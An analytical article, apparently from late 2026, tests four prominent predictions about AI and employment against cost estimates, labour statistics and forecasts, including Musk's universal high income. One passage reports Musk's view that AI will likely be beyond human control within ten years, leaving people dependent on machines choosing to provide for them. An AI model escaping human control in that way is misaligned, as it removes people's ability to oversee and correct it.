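The size of the checks is a bigger problem. The United States has about 270 million adults, so $60,000 for each would cost $16.2 trillion a year. Americans hold about $22 trillion in cash and bank deposits. If the Treasury paid for the checks with new money, the money supply would grow by about 74% in the first year. Output would have to grow as fast to keep prices stable, but American output grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026).

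Musk's idea would work better in an economy that was already growing very fast. Suppose output grew by 20% a year and people wanted to hold 20% more money. The government could then create about $4.4 trillion a year, or $16,000 for each adult, without raising prices, provided banks created none. This amount would grow with the economy and reach $60,000 after about seven years. The government could therefore afford the checks only some time into the boom, so they could not protect workers who lost their jobs at the start.

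Karl Widerquist, a political philosopher who has argued for a basic income for decades, thinks Musk's prediction about inflation is possible but "naïve". In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, he writes that governments will probably have to tax richer people so that they spend less while recipients spend more. He also considers "universal high income" a new name for a large universal basic income, since everyone gets the payment under both and can still earn more.

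There is no sign yet of the falling prices that Musk expects. Consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 5.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. On the podcast, Musk guessed that output would be growing faster than the money supply within about three years, which would be late 2028, so his forecast still has two years to run.

Falling prices would also encourage people to delay purchases and make debts harder to repay, as Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy* points out. If wages and prices fell by 10% a year, a fixed mortgage payment would take up a 69% larger share of a worker's pay after five years (1 ÷ 0.9^5 ≈ 1.69). Musk expects AI to solve the government's debt problem, but Fortune objects that deflation would make that debt harder to repay too. The objection holds only if total income in dollars falls or stagnates.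 If output grew by 20% while prices fell by 10%, total income would rise by 8% (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08), and the government could tax it to repay its debt. A worker whose pay was falling would still find a mortgage harder to repay.

### Who would own the machines?

Lower prices do not help someone with no income, because even very cheap food costs something. Musk's prediction therefore depends most on everyone receiving a share. Federal checks would provide that share and give businesses the paying customers that Hinton says they would lose. But the income from robots goes first to their owners.

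When the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked Musk in June 2026 about becoming the world's first trillionaire, Musk said his fortune "just represents some percentage ownership in companies that I built" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being...'*). If Tesla's robots do more of the world's work, the value of that ownership will grow without any law or vote, while everyone else will have to wait for the checks.

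Khosla made this objection in July, when he said he would modify Musk's prediction so that money would stop mattering in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". In *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, Lichtenberg (2026) links the remark to a 2024 essay on the Khosla Ventures website, in which Khosla warns that a small elite could thrive while others face instability. He proposes redistribution or a basic income to prevent this.

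American health care is a good reason to take Khosla's condition seriously, because it shows that a country can produce a great deal of something without making sure that everyone gets it. Stanciuc notes that Americans spent $14,775 per person on health care in 2024, almost twice the average in comparable rich countries, yet 26.7 million had no health insurance throughout 2025.

Marinescu told Fortune that the people who gain most from AI may later ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems, but that nobody yet knows exactly who those people will be. This is an argument for agreeing on the rules early. One option is to give people shares instead of checks, as Sanders's proposed wealth fund would. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who used to support a basic income, now also prefers collective ownership.

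Musk does not appear to have answered Sanyal, Widerquist or Khosla directly. His closest reply came in the July interview, when he said he was fine with paying "trillions in tax", according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. But when the interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked where the revenue for the checks would come from, he returned to his argument about inflation (Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*). At its June peak of about $1.1 trillion, his own fortune would have covered payments of $60,000 a year to every American adult for less than four weeks.

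Elsewhere in the interview, transcribed as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk says that people are unlikely to be in control in ten years, because AI will be so much more intelligent than they are. He expects everyone to have whatever they can think of that same year. His prediction about control makes the promise of a share harder to believe, because if he is right, no government could guarantee the checks, and people would have to hope that the machines chose to provide for them.

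### What $60,000 for every adult would cost

Musk has not said how high a universal high income would be. Paying $60,000 a year to each of 270 million US adults would cost $16.2 trillion, about 51% of the roughly $32 trillion the economy produces annually. That is more than twice total federal spending today.

Growth would reduce the share. For $16.2 trillion to be only 20% of output, the economy would have to produce $81 trillion in today's prices, or 2.53 times as much as now. The yearly growth needed to get there in *n* years is

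2.53^(1/*n*) − 1

which gives 9.7% for ten years and 4.8% for twenty.

| Yearly growth after inflation | Years until the cost falls to 20% of output |
|---|---|
| 2% | 47 |
| 3.4%, the rate in the third quarter of 2026 | 28 |
| 4.8% | 20 |
| 9.7% | 10 |

These figures assume that the number of adults stays the same. If it grew by 0.5% a year, the economy would have to grow about half a percentage point faster. China grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades, but it was catching up with richer countries and could copy their technology. No country at the technological frontier has sustained anything close to that rate for a decade. The 20-year version would require slower growth, but still more than double the rate of recent decades.

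Even 20% of output is a lot to collect. American federal, state and local governments now take about 26% of output in taxes. Adding 20% would bring the total to about 46%, slightly more than in France or Denmark, although the increase could be smaller if the checks replaced some existing benefits. Gates's proposed taxes on robots and AI use could supply part of the money.

The gross cost exaggerates how much money would move between people. Someone who receives $60,000 and pays $60,000 more in tax is no better or worse off. Widerquist says a basic income just large enough to eliminate official poverty would cost 2.67% of output, compared with over 9% half a century ago. Paying every adult about $16,000, roughly the poverty line for one person, would cost around 13% of output before taxes, so his figure must be a net cost. The distinction matters less for tax rates, because the government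 would still have to collect the full amount before paying it out.

A payment that stayed at $60,000 might also stop seeming high. Output per adult is about $119,000 today, so the payment would be worth half the average. In an economy 2.53 times as large, output per adult would be $300,000, and the payment would be worth a fifth of that. Recipients could still buy everything that $60,000 buys now, but people with higher incomes could outbid them for land and anything else that stayed scarce. If Congress raised the payment in line with average income, it would still cost 51% of output however fast the economy grew.

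### Do people on a guaranteed income stop working?

*Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the payments would cause the joblessness they are supposed to relieve. It predicts that AI will create new jobs, as earlier technologies did, but raises the concern that people who receive generous checks will stay home instead of looking for work.

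One of the largest American trials of cash payments found a small reduction in work. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman supported, gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Elizabeth Rhodes, who ran the study, said that recipients "worked slightly less" and spent most of the money on basic necessities, according to the economics blog MishTalk. Results published in 2024 showed that recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the comparison group, and their labor force participation rate was two percentage points lower.

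The trial is good evidence that $1,000 a month does not make most people quit. It can't show what would happen under Musk's plan, because $12,000 a year is too little to make work optional and recipients knew that the payments would end. Lottery winners are a closer comparison. Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote (2001) studied people in Massachusetts who had won prizes paid out over 20 years, and found that they earned about 11 cents less for every extra dollar they received annually. At that rate, a yearly check of $60,000 would reduce a worker's annual earnings by $6,600 on average. This estimate may not hold under Musk's plan, because all of a worker's friends could stop working too, which is rare among lottery winners.

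Whether a fall in work is harmful depends on when it happens. If robots can produce nearly everything, the economy loses very little when people stop working. If the checks start ten years too early, hospitals and builders will lose staff they cannot replace, and the government will have less income to tax. Starting them late would leave displaced workers with nothing to live on, which is the danger Hinton describes.

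Many people would probably keep working for reasons other than money. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that people get much of their satisfaction from relationships and now form most of those relationships at work. Musk, who has not needed to earn a living for decades, answered "Not me" when Kamath mentioned that some countries were moving toward a four-day or three-day week.

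### Musk's record and his stake in robots

Musk has been making dated forecasts about self-driving cars for more than a decade, and about Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, since 2021.

| Forecast made | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Teslas will drive themselves completely in about two years | Drivers still had to supervise them years later |
| October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip; an owner reported a coast-to-coast drive without intervening in December 2025 |
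| April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road in 2020 | Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
| January 2025 | Several thousand Optimus robots will be doing useful work by the end of the year | In January 2026 Musk said they were still in development and doing no significant factory work |
| November 2025 | Optimus production will, he hopes, begin at scale in 2026 | In June 2026 Rogelberg reported multiple production delays |

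All the forecasts were too early, though the cars could eventually do much of the self-driving he had promised. Lichtenberg quotes an online commenter who says Musk is often right in the end but "usually about 10–15 years early". If he is that early about optional work, it would arrive between 2046 and 2051 rather than in 2036. The Economist still takes his predictions seriously because it thinks he is doing more than any other entrepreneur to shape the future, and it credits him with pioneering mass-produced electric cars and reusable rockets.

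However, Musk's record with cars and rockets is a poor guide to the rest of his prediction. Tesla's engineers can keep working on a robot until it walks properly, but a universal high income would need Congress to pass a law and keep funding the payments for decades. Musk has no comparable record of predicting what legislatures will do.

Musk also has much to gain if investors believe him. His goal is for Optimus to make up 80% of Tesla's value, and at the forum he said humanoid robots would be the "biggest product ever". In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package for him worth up to $1 trillion, and one of its milestones is delivering a million robots. The prospect of a universal high income may also make people less hostile to machines that could take their jobs. This doesn't make his prediction false, but it is a reason to give more weight to the number of robots Tesla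 has delivered than to his promises.

In January 2026 Musk even said that saving for retirement "won't matter", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant because AI is going*. Following this advice is much riskier than ignoring it. Someone who saves and turns out not to need the money has given up some spending, but a person who stops saving and whose job disappears ten years before the checks arrive will have nothing to live on.

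## What employment figures and forecasts show by late 2026

A year after Hinton warned of massive unemployment, US unemployment is low. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, puts the rate for November 2026 at 4.0%, or 6.9 million people. The rate reached 10% in 2009 and almost 15% in April 2020. The labor force participation rate was 61.8%. The average working week in private companies was 34.4 hours, slightly longer than in 2024, so there is no sign yet of the four-day week Huang predicted.

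Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and the government lowered its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The unemployment rate fell anyway because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 people in November and 1 million over the year, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The low rate could therefore exclude some of the workers Hinton is worried about.

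The unemployment rate is unlikely to be leaving out very many people who have given up looking for work. If that million people had all kept looking for work and found none, the rate would be about 4.6%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives a broader count of 5.7 million people outside the labor force who wanted a job in August. Counting all of them as unemployed would have raised that month's rate from 4.1% to 7.2%. But this group already numbered about 5 million before the pandemic, and in August only 441,000 of them had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them.

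The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job is a better check on Hinton's warning. Retirement hardly affects it, and it falls when people lose their jobs, whether or not they look for another. It was 80.7% in November, according to the labor economist Guy Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026), unchanged from October and not far below its record of about 82% in 2000. Berger doubts that the labor force is really shrinking yet and thinks a loss of 6,000 jobs now "earns a shrug". When more people retire and fewer immigrate, a country needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. He expects unemployment to keep falling into early 2027 even if employment hardly grows.

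### Slow hiring instead of layoffs

Layoffs stayed rare in 2026, though many people had expected AI to cause a wave of them. New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in the four weeks to early November, the lowest on record, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1% of their workforce. Hiring was also slow, with 5.4 million people hired that month, a rate of 3.4% compared with about 3.9% in 2019.

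Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, or 0.3% of all layoffs at September's rate. The count leaves out jobs lost when companies quietly stop filling vacancies, and it may include layoffs caused by falling sales that companies preferred to blame on AI. The monthly numbers vary too much to be a good measure of AI's effect on jobs. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a record 38,579 job cuts attributed to AI in May and only 1,265 in October, although AI was more capable by then.

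Goldman has also estimated AI's net effect on jobs, including cuts that companies did not announce. Sina Finance's *高盛研究发现* (2026), a Chinese summary from August, gives the bank's estimates for the preceding year. AI eliminated about 25,000 American jobs a month and created about 9,000, and the net loss of 16,000 raised the unemployment rate by around 0.1 percentage points. Lichtenberg puts the loss at about 11,000 a month in affected industries as of June. Goldman economist Joseph Briggs put the monthly loss in industries such as technology, consulting and graphic design at 10,000 to 15,000, according to The News International's *AI will cost 15m US jobs* (2026).

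All of these numbers are small compared with a labor force of 171 million and with the ten-year forecasts. Goldman's forecast of 15 million displaced workers works out to 125,000 a month, five times the 25,000 jobs a month it estimates AI has been eliminating. The Senate staff's forecast of 97 million would require about 800,000 a month. Displacement would have to speed up a great deal to match either forecast, which could still happen because companies usually adopt a new technology slowly at first.

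Goldman estimates that employment in the kinds of construction that data centers use has risen by 319,000 since 2022, compared with the trend in construction as a whole. Huang's claim in August 2026 that chip plants and data centers were creating "hundreds of thousands of jobs" was therefore reasonable. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from the 319,000 would not give AI's net effect on employment, because the layoff figure counts announcements, the construction figure is a deviation from a trend, and some of the builders would otherwise have been working on something else.

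### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence that AI may be reducing employment comes from data on people in their early twenties. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI and measured how employment changed between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026.

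| Workers in the ADP sample | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 35 to 49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |

News reports usually quote a figure of 19%, which compares the last two rows (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). It means that employment of young people in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in less exposed ones, not that it has fallen by 19%. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed occupations. Young workers in those occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022.

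A cut in hiring affects the youngest workers first. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and hires 25 people aged 22 each year, all of whom stay. It has 100 employees aged 22 to 25. If it starts hiring only 20 a year, then after four years it has 80 employees that age, a fall of 20%, while its total workforce has shrunk by just 2%. Nobody has lost a job, so neither layoffs nor claims for unemployment benefits have risen.

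Brynjolfsson and colleagues can report both a large gap for young people and no sign of job losses across the economy because young workers in the most exposed groups are a small share of the sample. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of it, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the missing jobs would be no more than about 1.2% of employment in the sample (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.012).

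It is uncertain whether AI caused the gap, but there are good reasons to suspect it. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has kept widening since, although interest rates peaked long before. It remains when the researchers leave out technology firms. It is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help them do the tasks themselves.

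The main reason for doubt is education. Employment of young workers grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When the researchers allow for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference halves to 9 points. When they also allow for interest rates and remote work, it falls to 8 points and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be especially good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. If so, allowing for education removes part of AI's real effect.

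Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. On whether AI caused the gap, Brynjolfsson and colleagues write in a summary published with the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that they "cannot yet answer that question definitively". The hiring problem for these young people is well established, at least among ADP's customers, but AI could account for anything from very little to most of it.

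### Missing office jobs and other possible causes

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, covers office workers of all ages. It estimates that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace (described in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). As in the Stanford study, the shortfall comes mostly from employers hiring fewer people.

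The estimate depends heavily on the trend it assumes. The gap would disappear if, even without AI, white-collar employment would have grown two-thirds of a percentage point more slowly each year since 2019. It is more certain that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. But some decline was likely anyway, because many companies had hired more office staff than they needed during a boom shortly before that date.

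Higher interest rates are the other obvious possible cause of weaker hiring, because they discourage companies from expanding. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so a simple comparison of hiring before and after 2022 cannot separate their effect from AI's. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in both the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That is rather early for AI to be the cause, because few employers had begun using chatbots by then.

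Studies from other countries have had mixed results. In *Generative AI* (October 2026), the Banque de France reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but finds no discernible fall in total headcount. This closely resembles the American result. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November 2026 report by the news site Head Topics. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a general slowdown. In the ADP data, by contrast, employment of young Americans in less exposed jobs grew by 10%.

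Employment did fall in call centers, Hinton's main example. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that global call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, which followed more than a decade of growth. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. It is still modest for the work that AI is supposed to do best, and it has not reached every country. The Philippine industry association told The Straits Times that its call center and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

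Revelio also reports that in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Many of these workers can therefore still find another job, contrary to Hinton's long-term prediction. If AI improves at sales and office work too, these jobs will be a less reliable alternative.

Some of AI's effect may be on pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 using records of what people ask Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to do. They report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in heavily exposed occupations after 2023, but no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a change in employment but none in base pay. The two results may be compatible, because a fall in employment confined to people under 26 would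 barely change an average for all ages.

In their wage results, Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, find by far the largest decline, 24.3%, among service workers. But restaurant and hotel workers do little of their work with a chatbot, and their wages rose unusually fast during the labor shortages after the pandemic, so a later slowdown may have nothing to do with AI.

Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, said in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market. This is compatible with most of the studies above, because he was describing the whole labor market and they find their clearest effects in small parts of it. Young programmers and customer service workers, for example, are finding it harder to get jobs.

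### How many businesses and workers use AI?

AI could also have had little effect on jobs because many employers have barely begun to use it. The Census Bureau's survey puts the share of American businesses using AI at 25.0%, according to Lichtenberg's report on the Goldman figures. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Growth in AI use has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees. Most businesses are that small, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI is probably well above a quarter.

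In the survey, 28.2% of businesses also expect to use AI within six months. This is much more likely to be the expected total than additional businesses, as Lichtenberg describes them, because that would mean adoption doubling to 53% in half a year. If so, adoption is growing by about six percentage points a year and would take roughly four more years to reach half of all businesses. It could grow faster, since adoption is already 2.3 points higher than businesses predicted six months ago.

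Surveys of workers give a higher figure. In a Gallup survey of American employees for the third quarter of 2026, 53% said they use AI at work at least a few times a year, though only 16% use it daily. Someone who uses AI only a few times a year is unlikely to put a colleague out of work. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share no higher than before.

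Slow adoption is good news for workers now, but it makes today's figures a weak test of what AI will do once most employers rely on it. The ADP data end in June 2026, and many of their job records predate that year's AI agents.

Other observers think that wider use of AI need not cause many job losses. Lichtenberg reports that the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan sees people spending less time on the core task of their work and more on checking and supervising. The political writer Richard Hanania suggests that managers may keep employees they no longer need because they like having people to manage or want someone to share the blame. This is speculation. Even if he is right, this may only delay job losses, because a competitor without the extra staff could charge less.

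One recent figure on working hours is also discouraging for Huang's four-day week, but it is weaker evidence than the Danish comparison of AI users and non-users, which found no real change in hours. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a finding by the workplace analytics company ActivTrak that people who use AI work 90 minutes a day more than those who do not. The gap does not show that AI lengthened their day, because people with too much to do have the most reason to try it.

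### What forecasters expect

Goldman Sachs expects the current mix of slow hiring and few layoffs to last about another year. It forecasts that the economy will grow by 2.4% in 2027 without a recession, and that displacement by AI will have a larger effect only in later years.

The bank expects a delay because companies have usually waited for a recession before replacing workers with machines. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Briggs tracked the share of Americans in routine jobs such as clerk, secretary and machine operator. That share held steady while the economy grew, dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterward. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. On that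 pattern, a severe recession that added four points to unemployment would eliminate about 16% of the jobs in those occupations.

The mechanism is plausible. The manager of an insurance office with ten clerks may need only eight but put off dismissing the other two while business is good. When revenue falls, she has to cut costs and lets them go, and when claims pick up again she finds that eight are enough. If Briggs is right, low unemployment in 2026 is weak evidence against Hinton, and the next recession will be a much better test.

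Those dismissals could be especially hard on older workers. They have mostly kept their jobs so far. But Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that workers who lose jobs exposed to AI take about five weeks longer to find another, and that those aged 35 and over suffer most.

In the most alarming of the dated forecasts, Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The earliest of those dates has passed with unemployment near 4%. For unemployment to reach even 10% by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by about 10 million in three and a half years, or roughly 245,000 a month. That is about fifteen times Goldman's estimate of the current net loss. American unemployment rose from 5% to 10% in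 less than two years after the 2008 financial crisis, so a deep recession could still raise it to 10%, but AI would then be only part of the cause.

Amodei has since sounded more optimistic. Fortune reported in May 2026 that he had appealed to the Jevons paradox, a Victorian economist's observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, "everyone does the 10% of the job". This is Huang's argument, and it also depends on demand rising, in this case tenfold.

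Amodei's company, Anthropic, still publishes bleak possibilities. In September 2026 it described how the American job market might change under three levels of disruption by AI. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) leads with a loss of one in five white-collar jobs within four years. This is a scenario rather than a forecast, and the loss would be far milder than what Amodei described in 2025 if most of the people affected found other work.

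*Workforce in motion*, a report from the consulting firm McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the United States could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. However, about 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) might have to change occupation, and only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. Most of the shrinking jobs are lower-paid ones in offices, shops and transport. Many of the growing ones are in health care, construction and management, and about 85% of them require a credential or certificate. A claims clerk who loses a job, for example, cannot quickly retrain as a nurse. The economy could therefore have as many vacancies as Huang expects while many of the workers Hinton expects to be displaced remain unemployed for a long time.

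All of these forecasts depend on how soon AI can do more than it does now, and forecasters disagree widely about that. Dwarkesh Patel now forecasts that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he gives AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason he changed his mind, and he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

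Ege Erdil, whose median estimate for full automation is 2040, gave about a 20% chance that self-improving AI would lead to systems better than any human expert before 2029. The ten-year gap between the 2030 and 2040 forecasts exaggerates the disagreement, because matching experts is an earlier milestone than automating all work. A system can match the best surgeon at diagnosis years before anyone has built enough robots to perform surgery.

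Even Erdil's more cautious forecast of 2040 offers little comfort to anyone planning a career, because a student who graduates in 2027 would then be in her mid-thirties. That date also falls in the middle of the period in which Musk expects work to become optional. Hinton's condition is that AI can do any job a displaced worker might move to. If Patel is right, AI could meet much of that condition for office work before Amodei's five years are over, though employers would still need time to adopt the technology.

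### The four predictions against the figures

None of the four men named a statistic that would prove him wrong, so the tests below are based on their arguments. Gates's and Musk's predictions are about 2035 or later, so a lack of early signs in 2026 counts less against them than it would if their dates were closer. Huang expects total employment to grow. The best recent figure is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which reported in September that employers had added an average of 31,000 jobs a month over the year before August, or growth of about 0.2% a year.

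| Prediction | What should be visible by now | What should be visible by its date | What the figures show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, November 2025: massive unemployment | Rising job losses in call centers and other exposed offices, and too few new jobs to make up for them | No date; eventually, employment among people aged 25 to 54 far below 80% even when the economy is growing | Unemployment is 4.0% and employment at those ages is 80.7%. Call center employment is 5.3% below its peak, and young people in exposed occupations find fewer openings |
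| Huang, August 2025: every job changes, and a four-day week is probable | AI in use in most occupations, total employment growing and the working week getting shorter | No date; full-time hours near 32 a week with no cut in weekly pay | 53% of employees use AI at work at least occasionally. Employment is growing very slowly, and the average week is 34.4 hours, no shorter than in 2024 |
| Gates, February 2025: people not needed "for most things" | Cheap expert advice from AI, and less demand for the people who used to give it | Early 2035 for expert advice, with no date for physical work; employers with little reason to hire people for either | Chatbots give the advice, but employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations has kept pace with that of their peers. Health care added 17,000 jobs in November |
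| Musk, November 2025: work becomes optional | Much faster growth, falling prices and robots doing useful work in large numbers | 2035 to 2045, or 2036 in his later version; people without earnings living comfortably on an income they can rely on | Output grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, and prices rose by 3.7% over the past year. Tesla's robots are late, and Congress has not created a universal high income |
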